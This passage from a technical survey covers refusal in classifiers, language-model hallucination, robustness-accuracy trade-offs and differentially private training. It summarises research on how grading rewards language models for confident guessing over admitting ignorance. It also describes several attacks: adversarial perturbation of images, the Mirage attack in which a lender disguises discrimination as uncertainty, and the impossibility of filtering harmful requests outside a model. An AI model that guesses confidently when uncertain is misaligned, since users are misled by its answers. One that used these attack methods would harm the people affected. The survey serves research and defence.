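Suppose a patient is ill if a blood marker lies between two unknown values, and healthy otherwise. In the training data, patients with values from 4 to 6 are ill, patients below 3 are healthy, and nobody has a value above 6. The learner might choose the rule "ill from 3.5 to 6", which labels a new patient with a value of 8 healthy. The rule "ill from 3.5 to 9" fits the training data equally well but labels this patient ill, so the learner declines to classify the patient. The full algorithm repeatedly looks for a rule that agrees with the chosen one on the training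 data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and refuses to classify the inputs on which the two disagree. It stops when it can find no such rule.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee limits the share of test inputs that the system answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses to roughly √(d/n) each, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the permitted rules are. For intervals d is 2, so with 10,000 examples √(d/n) is 1.4%, and the full bound is several times that.

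The conditions are demanding:

- The correct rule belongs to the class that the learner searches, and it applies to the attacker's inputs as well. The paper has a version without the first assumption, but its guarantees are weaker.
- The learner sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it answers any of them.
- The learner can find the best-fitting rule in the class, which nobody can promise for neural networks.
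- There are many more examples than d. For a large network d can exceed the number of training examples, and the bound then says nothing.

The result is consistent with Tramèr's because a detector in that theorem is fixed before the attack, whereas this learner inspects the attacker's whole batch before deciding what to refuse. An insurer that processed applications once a month could work in batches, but a car could not. The guarantee also allows the learner to refuse everything unfamiliar, so if the insurer expanded into a country with a different population, it could keep the guarantee by refusing every applicant there.

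### Language models and "I don't know"

A language model can say that it doesn't know, but it often gives a confident false answer instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this partly to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any chance of being right therefore makes guessing the higher-scoring choice on average: a guess with a 10% chance earns an average of 0.1 points, while declining earns none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to select ones that guess.

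"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, so a model breaks even on answering when its confidence equals t. If t is 75%, a mistake loses three points. A model with 30% confidence would expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from answering and should decline, while one with 80% confidence would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

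OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly. The newer model has higher selective accuracy, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, at 46% compared with 24%. That is progress, but more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong.

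Changing how answers are scored can reward a model for declining, but the model still needs a signal for when to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that had no good answer, such as those that rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. These models are now well over a year old, so the figures may not describe current ones. The finding about reasoning is still plausible, because such training typically rewards a model for reaching a final answer.

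Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap for two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family, using the probability of the first word of the answer as the score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average gap was 10.7 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and 8.2 for the one with 12 billion. The smaller model's gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the quarter where people and models disagreed most, so the score was weakest where a user would most want a warning. Long answers are harder to score than multiple choice because they can mix correct and incorrect sentences, and researchers have not agreed on a confidence score for them.

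Refusal in language models also serves to withhold harmful material from people who disguise their requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably block harmful requests or answers.

### Who gets refused

Refusing a case keeps the system from making an error, but it can still harm the person. A patient may wait longer for a diagnosis, or go without one if no doctor is available. These harms can fall unevenly across groups. Jones and colleagues (2021) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention often raised average accuracy while widening the difference between groups, and that it could lower accuracy for some groups.

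That last effect happens when a model's confidence ranks its answers badly. Suppose a model gives right answers for 60 of a group's 100 members and wrong answers for the other 40. If it has learned a misleading cue, it may assign high confidence to the wrong answers and low confidence to the right ones. A confidence threshold might then withhold 30 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the 65 people who get an answer would fall from 60% to 46%. The average over a large population would hide this drop, so a developer has to plot a separate accuracy-coverage curve for each group.

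An institution could also exploit refusal deliberately. Rabanser describes an attack called Mirage, in which a dishonest lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for people the lender does not want to serve. The predictions are still correct, so the model's accuracy looks normal. But their confidence falls below the threshold, so the lender turns these people away as "uncertain" and appears cautious to outsiders.

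In the proposed defence, Confidential Guardian, an auditor first runs the model on a reference set and compares its confidence with its accuracy. If the model is right for 95% of some group but reports 60% confidence, somebody may have suppressed the confidence. The lender could still show the auditor one set of figures and use another, so the defence also requires a *zero-knowledge proof* that the reported confidence came from the deployed model. This is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the lender doesn't have to disclose the model.

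In experiments on images and tabular records, the check exposed the artificial uncertainty. It can do so only if the reference set includes people like those the lender targeted, so whoever chooses that set has to anticipate the discrimination. The check also cannot catch a lender that collects too little data about a group. The model's uncertainty about them would then be genuine and its confidence well calibrated, but the lender would still turn them away. A rule about what must happen after a refusal, such as a prompt decision by a member of staff, would protect people in both cases.

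### Fixing the refusal rate in advance

Published tests of refusal are hard to compare because designers choose their own attacks, inputs and thresholds. A more decisive experiment would settle these beforehand. Designers would commit to a system that answers, say, at least 95% of ordinary inputs overall and at least 90% in every sizeable group. Attackers would then get the complete system and several months to try slightly altered or wholly unfamiliar inputs. The experiment would measure how often they made the system give a wrong answer instead of refusing.

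For slightly altered inputs, a system that can refuse is naturally compared with the best classifier that answers everything, with the classifier attacked at half the radius. If refusing systems never did clearly better, that would be strong evidence that refusal doesn't make robustness easier to achieve. If one did, and kept doing so as attacks improved, then either someone has found a better way to classify or slow computation matters after all. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, so refusal could work there even if it failed against small changes.

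Theory could settle part of the question too. A fast version of Tramèr's construction would turn any good detector into a usable robust classifier, though Tramèr thinks the present approach is unlikely to produce a fast version. If a guarantee like that of Goldwasser and colleagues held for neural networks whose inputs arrive one at a time, designers would have a fail-safe default that did not depend on guessing the attacker's method.

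## Does robustness conflict with generalisation?

Tramèr argues that building a system that refuses altered inputs is about as hard as building a classifier that gets them right, so it matters whether one classifier can have both high robust accuracy and high standard accuracy. Papernot wanted security goals to align with generalisation, but classifiers that resist attacks have usually made more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is inherent in the task or whether larger models and more data would remove it.

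### Training against an attacker

*Adversarial training* is the main way to make a classifier robust. It replaces the average loss on the training examples with the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le r}\mathrm{loss}(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

The maximum is the attacker's search and the minimum is the developer's, nested as Mądry and colleagues proposed. Nobody can carry out either search exactly for a neural network, so for each batch of images the computer does the following:

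1. It moves each image to a random point within r of the original.
2. It works out how the loss depends on each pixel and shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It brings back any pixel that has moved more than r from its original value, then repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, whose labels stay the same.

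With ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, an update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The ordinarily trained network had a standard accuracy of 92.2%.

| Radius r | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
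|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

At the largest radius, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy by 12.6 points. When half of each batch was unaltered images, standard accuracy recovered to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%.

Adversarial training does not always lower standard accuracy. On handwritten digits, training against very small changes raised it from 99.31% to 99.41%. Adversarial training also helped when there were few training examples, especially for digits, perhaps because the altered copies acted as extra data. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank and then became a loss. A shortage of data alone would not obviously explain this pattern, and Tsipras and colleagues looked for a conflict that would remain even with unlimited data.

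### One strong feature and many weak ones

Their example has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains one strong feature, which is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also contains d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

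Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the label −1, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is safe, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

A more sophisticated classifier would have the same problem. Among 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is wrong for about 500. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it gets at least 400 of those 500 right. It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they contradict the strong one. The attacker can create the same contradiction in the other 9,500 inputs, and the classifier cannot distinguish it from a natural one. It will get at most 20% of these right, or 1,900 inputs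 (19% of the total). In the remaining 500, the attack makes both kinds of feature point to the wrong label, and a classifier whose 100 mistakes were all on natural contradictions gets all of these wrong.

If the strong feature is right with probability p, the general bound is

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{standard accuracy}\big)$$

With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this limit, because it applies to every classifier, however it was trained.

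This seems to contradict the argument by Papernot, McDaniel and others that nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input. No such classifier exists in this example, because an altered input labelled +1 can be identical to a natural input labelled −1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, by its definition, this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection is reasonable when a change turns an input into a typical member of the other class. But if photographs contain weak features like these, people do not see them and would still give the altered photograph its original label.

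### Are the fragile features in the data or the network?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs do contain such features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change. The shape of the ears might be a robust feature of cats, whereas a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might be useful but fragile. Their main experiment went as follows:

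1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat". To a person, it looks like a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on a data set made entirely of such pictures, and test it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

On CIFAR-10 the new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right. Guessing would have got 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. The visible content of the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the new network must have learned mainly from the alterations. In a harsher version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A network that relied on the visible content would then call every dog a cat and do worse than guessing,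 but the new network still got 43.7% right.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's features instead, the newly trained network had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness.

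Fragile features would also explain why attacks made on one network often work on another, since independently trained networks would learn the same features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original network. If the explanation is right, robust training lowers standard accuracy by stopping the network from using real evidence. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

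*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a rival account that puts the weakness in the network instead of the data. It starts from the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 fully separate patterns of activity, but it can store 100 features if their patterns overlap. This overlapping storage, called *superposition*, causes little trouble as long as few features are present at once. Suppose the pattern for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 other features. An attacker who activates each of the 50 by 0.2 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as a real cat might.

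Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer, the networks overlapped them more and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could not measure this overlap directly in ResNet-18, an image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activity from a small number of features. It reconstructed the activity of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately, which suggests less overlap. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

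Experiments on the small networks give causal evidence that superposition and robustness each affect the other, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 and see whether its robustness changed. They also suggest that the alterations to the mislabelled pictures contain mixtures of useful features, so the two accounts could both be partly right. The accounts imply different remedies, because a larger network would have room to store features separately but would not make fragile evidence in the data any less fragile. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition would make the trade-off unavoidable, though their argument supports this only for a network of a given size.

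### Simple models and small data sets

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that robustness can conflict with generalisation because the permitted classifiers are too simple. Suppose there are 100,000 features, each +1 or −1, that match the label 51% of the time. When the label is +1, their total averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the total by 50,000 and reverse its sign. Any other weighted total is vulnerable too. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, removes every such change, so its robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy. Rounding would not help in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak features can take any value.

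In Nakkiran's other, less encouraging example, the label is a complicated function of a long string of bits, and one extra feature also reveals the label, but through a signal small enough for an attacker to erase. An ordinary classifier can rely on that feature. A robust classifier has to compute the function, which can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the string. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but for a long string it would take too long to run.

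Other researchers blame a lack of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two round clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. They chose the clouds so that one training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. A robust classifier also exists, but learning it takes about r²√d examples, ignoring constants, and no learning algorithm needs many fewer. For a fixed r, the extra data grows with √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 brightness values and 388 for a larger image with 150,528.

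The reason is that one example gives only a rough estimate of the direction from one cloud to the other. Its errors in individual dimensions mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose changes that make them add up. More examples make each error smaller. Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. Its standard accuracy was about 87%.

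Raghunathan and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) that the loss of standard accuracy can come from having too few training examples. In a simple curve-fitting problem, robust training did worse than ordinary training on new points, but the difference shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help through *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary model labels a large collection of unlabelled examples and the robust model trains on both these and the original labelled examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proved that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both standard and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, regardless of the number of labelled examples.

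These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tsipras and colleagues, who saw adversarial training go from helpful to harmful as they added data. Both patterns could occur on one data set, with the harm first growing and then shrinking. The two accounts disagree about what happens with far more data than anyone has tried, since the gap closes in the curve-fitting problem but remains in the model of Tsipras and colleagues however much data is added.

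Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. They found that images of different classes in standard data sets are farther apart than the usual attack radius. If any two images from different classes are more than 2r apart, an image altered by at most r is still closer to its original than to any image of another class. Some classifier could then label all the images correctly and robustly.

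That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs usually differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while 2r is only 0.12. A sample from that model would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the model's distribution. Separation shows that a robust labelling of the measured images exists, but not that it would work for new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

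### The law of robustness

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may have to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke proved a result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure how smooth a function is by its *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If L is 2, moving an input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. Their law applies to a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it requires

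$$L\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof can be sketched in a few steps:

1. The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that a smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its average. Such a function has little freedom to follow the random noise in the labels.
2. For any one function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching the noise in n labels is about exp(−nd/L²).
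3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ appreciably.
4. For one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. A model with 50,000 parameters may be able to fit them, but its Lipschitz constant L would be about √3,072, or 55. Reducing L to about 1 would take 50,000 × 3,072 parameters, or about 154 million. On this account, networks that fit their data are often fragile because they are too small to fit it smoothly.

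The formula is a better guide to how these quantities scale than to their actual values. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of data and to models with several outputs, and proves a version whose explicit constant is at most 1/512. The law also assumes isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and obtains a bound that grows only as the d-th root of n. For CIFAR-10 that root is 1.004, so the bound rules out very little.

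Smoothness on the training data is also different from robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between them an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves some links between the two, but these are still lower bounds on L, so they do not show that a model large enough to be smooth will resist attacks on images it has never seen.

### How far a robust boundary has to move

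Nakkiran's first example showed that a flexible classifier can sometimes avoid the conflict. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a general result for two classes when the classifier may take any form. It compares two ideal classifiers. The Bayes classifier knows the true distribution and picks the more probable class at every point, which gives the best possible standard accuracy. The robust classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error at radius r. Each divides the input space into two regions separated by a boundary.

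Within any bounded part of the space, the theorem limits the distance between the two classifiers' regions to at most a constant times √r if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times r if it is smooth. When r is 0.01, these limits are constant multiples of 0.1 and 0.01, respectively.

Suppose the optimal robust classifier's region for "ill" extends a distance D into territory where "healthy" is more probable. We can try to improve it by relabelling a ball of radius D/2 there as "healthy". The theorem assumes that the advantage of the more probable class grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary, so the gain in accuracy, relative to the size of the ball, is proportional to D. But relabelling also creates a new boundary around the ball, where an attacker can flip inputs within a strip of width about r. The resulting loss, relative to the size of the ball,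 is proportional to r/D. The gain exceeds the loss if D is larger than a constant times r/D, that is, if D is larger than a constant times √r. D cannot be that large, because an optimal classifier cannot be improved. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the ball can have a fixed size however small D is, and the same reasoning limits D to a constant times r.

Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier conflicts among simple classifiers. They describe the conflict found by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but that bound covers all classifiers. The two theorems are still compatible, because the newer one requires smooth probability densities, whereas the strong feature in the older one takes only two values. The newer theorem's constant also typically grows with the dimension, in proportion to d when the boundary is smooth. In the example with weak features, r is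 6/√d, so d times r is 6√d. This grows without limit as d increases, so the theorem allows the boundary to move a long way. A small shift of the boundary can also affect many inputs if most of them lie close to it.

The version for finite data needs an enormous number of examples. A learner that assumes nothing about the form of the boundary needs examples everywhere the boundary might be, at a scale finer than r. Filling a unit cube in d dimensions with cells of width s takes about (1/s)^d cells. Morris and colleagues' result requires roughly (1/r)^(Cd) examples, where C is between 3/2 and 3. If r is 0.1 and C is 2, that is 10,000 examples in two dimensions and 10^40 in 20 dimensions. They attribute part of this to their method of proof, but even the (1/r)^d they would have hoped for is 10^20 in 20 dimensions.

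These numbers are enough for the guarantee, but a learner that exploits structure in the data might need far fewer. The theorem is good evidence that, in principle, small attacks need not force a large conflict between robustness and generalisation when the dimension is moderate, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone can collect enough data to avoid one.

### How widely a network's concepts spread

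*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why so many networks are both accurate and fragile. It defines a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this includes photographs of cats, but also any pattern of static that the network classifies as a cat with that much confidence.

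To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

$$\frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

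If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, this equals 10. The other method uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. With a realistic number of samples, it underestimates the dimension when the true value is high, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

Both methods were applied to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The space of possible images has 3,072 dimensions.

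| Measure | Network's perceptual manifolds | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |

The paper's opening illustration mixes the two measures by comparing 3,060 with 20, but the difference is very large on either one. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gives a similar result. Its input images had 150,528 values, and its manifolds for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters all had participation ratios above 135,000.

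The more dimensions a manifold has, the closer it comes to other points in the space around it. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random CIFAR-10-sized images, with 3,072 values each, have an average squared distance of 3,072/6, or 512. A low-dimensional manifold is about that far from a random image. In a toy model with ellipsoids, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional shapes to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. If the network's "cat" region comes close to every image, a slight change to a photograph of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

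If so, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images should be further from them. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The average squared distance from random images to the manifolds rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above the 10 of natural images. Most samples from the manifolds looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks looked recognisably like a horse, a dog or a deer.

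The test on 18 networks is correlational, and robustness could well be the cause of the lower dimension. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries of each class away from the training images, which could shrink the regions of high confidence as a side effect. Part of the lower dimension may also reflect lower confidence. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so the fixed threshold of 90% excludes many real photographs of the class from a robust network's manifold. The measures describe how widely the set of images above the threshold spreads, not its dimension in the strict sense, which is the full 3,072 for any continuous classifier because small enough changes in any direction stay inside the set.

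A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds, without showing them any attacks, and see whether they became more robust at the same level of confidence. If they did, combining accuracy and robustness would look more feasible, because natural images of a class already occupy very few dimensions. That low dimension would also weaken the explanation that networks are fragile because they are too small. If the law of robustness used 20 dimensions instead of 3,072, fitting CIFAR-10 smoothly would take about a million parameters, and many fragile networks have more than that.

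### Present scores

Researchers compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network against the same set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the best published robust accuracy in 2018 was the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported. The highest score that Salvatore and colleagues quote is 71.07%, for a network from 2023, and newer entries may have passed it. That network's true robust accuracy may be lower, since an untried attack could succeed where the standard ones fail. Proofs guarantee much lower accuracy, such as the 35.5% certified for another network at the same radius in the 2026 verification competition.

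Adversarial training also still lowers standard accuracy, but some of the loss seems to come from the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images for which an attack can change the model's prediction using only a tenth of the usual radius. When they trained with much weaker changes to these images, standard accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly moved. Weakening the changes to all the other images badly reduced robustness. The full-strength changes to the difficult images had apparently lowered standard accuracy without making the model more robust.

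### Telling a lasting conflict from a temporary one

A conflict in principle would mean that no classifier, whatever its size and training, could be robust and also match the best possible standard accuracy. This is certain when r is large enough for an attacker to change what a picture shows. At eight brightness levels people still recognise the pictures, which suggests that a classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people cannot see, so human vision does not show that robustness is compatible with the highest possible accuracy. Any conflict in principle that remains unresolved may therefore concern only the last few points of standard accuracy.

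The conflict is much larger with present data and computing power, probably for several reasons. Robust accuracy is far lower on new images than on training images, which suggests a lack of data. Better methods can also recover some of the lost accuracy, as shown by the gains from using unlabelled examples and from treating difficult images more gently.

An experiment with artificial pictures could separate the two. Researchers would write a program that generates unlimited labelled images and train pairs of networks on them, one normally and one adversarially. They would increase the number of images and the size of the networks together, and track the difference in standard accuracy. They would also have to check that people still gave the altered pictures their original labels, and that the pictures contained fragile features like those of real photographs. They could check for fragile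 features by repeating the experiment with mislabelled images.

If the difference shrank towards zero, the conflict would come from a lack of data and computing power, and developers could work out how much of each they need from how fast it shrank. If it levelled off, the cause could be the images themselves, or adversarial training could be failing to find a robust classifier that exists. Because the researchers would know exactly how the program makes its pictures, they could find out which is true for very small images by calculating the best possible standard and robust accuracy.

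## Does privacy conflict with generalisation?

Papernot hoped that security goals would align with generalisation, and theory supports this more for privacy than for robustness. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, also provably limits the generalisation gap. Yet models trained with differential privacy usually make more mistakes than models trained without it, especially on unusual cases.

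### Why a private model has a small gap

Suppose a training algorithm is differentially private with δ = 0, and the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1. The link to generalisation takes three steps:

1. Replace one training record with a fresh draw from the same source. By the definition of differential privacy, the probability of any set of possible models changes by at most a factor of e^ε.
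2. The average loss on any given example therefore changes by at most e^ε − 1. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) gives a short proof.
3. Compare the losses on the record that came out. The original model trained on it, and for the new model it is fresh data. Averaged over all the records and all the data sets the developer might have drawn, the difference is the generalisation gap.

$$\big|\,\text{average generalisation gap}\,\big| \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} - 1$$

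If ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.105, so the error on new data is on average at most 10.5 percentage points above the error on the training data. If ε is 2, it is 6.39, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−ε). This limit is 9.5 percentage points for ε = 0.1 and 86 for ε = 2, so the guarantee is still almost useless at the larger value.

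The result holds on average across data sets, but a developer has only one. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) proved that the gap is also small with high probability, and applied this to the reuse of test sets. Contestants in machine learning competitions submit many models to the same test set and adjust them after seeing the scores. Their models gradually fit the test set and often do worse on fresh data. If the organisers add suitable noise to each score, the test set stays reliable for longer. The obvious method of answering m questions that depend on earlier answers needs an amount of data proportional to m, but the private method needs an amount roughly proportional to √m.

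Guarantees are weaker when δ is not zero, as with DP-SGD, the usual private training method. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives a bound for this case, but it requires ε to be at most 0.5 and includes a term proportional to n√(δ/ε), where n is the number of records. With a million records and ε = 0.1, δ has to be far below 10⁻¹³ for the bound to be informative. Private models often have small generalisation gaps at much larger values of ε and δ, but these theorems do not explain why.

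### Teachers who vote

Papernot's main example of privacy and accuracy improving together was PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed it to work with any kind of model:

1. The owner divides the sensitive records into separate parts, say 250, and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part.
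2. The owner collects unlabelled examples that are not sensitive, and the teachers vote on a label for each one.
3. A program adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Another model, the student, learns from the public examples and the released labels. The owner publishes the student and keeps the teachers secret.

Each record belongs to only one teacher, so removing it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 200 to 50, one vote makes no difference and the noise is unlikely to change the result. If it is 126 to 124, one vote could change the result, so the released label could reveal something about a single record. The total privacy loss depends only on how many labels the student receives, so it doesn't grow when the public queries the student.

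The analysis counts a smaller privacy loss for a label when a clear majority of teachers agree on it. In the digits experiment, with 100 released labels, this gives an ε of 2.04, compared with about 5.8 for a standard analysis that ignores how the teachers voted. The lower ε depends on the private data, so an owner who wants to publish it has to add noise to it as well.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) then added the option of withholding a label. The program adds noise to the highest vote count and releases a label only if the result exceeds a threshold. When the teachers' votes are split, releasing a label weakens privacy more and the label is more likely to be wrong, so withholding it helps both privacy and accuracy. The table compares the two versions at particular settings. Lower ε means stronger privacy.

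| Data | 2016 method | 2018 method | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0%, ε = 2.04 | 98.5%, ε = 1.97 | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 90.7%, ε = 8.19 | 91.6%, ε = 4.96 | 92.8% |
| Census records | 83.0%, ε = 2.66 | 83.7%, ε = 1.90 | 85.0% |
| Printed symbols, 150 classes | 72.4%, ε = 4.3 | 75.5%, ε = 2.03 | 82.2% |

Accuracy and privacy improved on all four data sets, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the threshold, because the 2018 method also used a different kind of noise. The threshold check was also fairly loose. For the digits, the threshold was 200 votes out of 250 and the noise had a standard deviation of 150, so a unanimous vote would pass about 63% of the time, and a label with only half the votes would pass about 31% of the time.

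The comparison is also between two private methods, and both were less accurate than ordinary training on every data set. The better one was behind by up to 6.7 percentage points. PATE's design suggests one reason. If the insurer has a single record of a rare disease, only one of the 250 teachers was trained on it. The other 249 will usually outvote that teacher, or the program will withhold the label, so the student cannot learn about the disease. The privacy guarantee depends on this, because a student that learned from one teacher's vote would reveal that teacher's data.

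### A disease that appears once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate models often have to learn from such lone records. The argument uses a precise definition of *label memorisation*. For record i, with input x_i and label y_i, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr[f^{-i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

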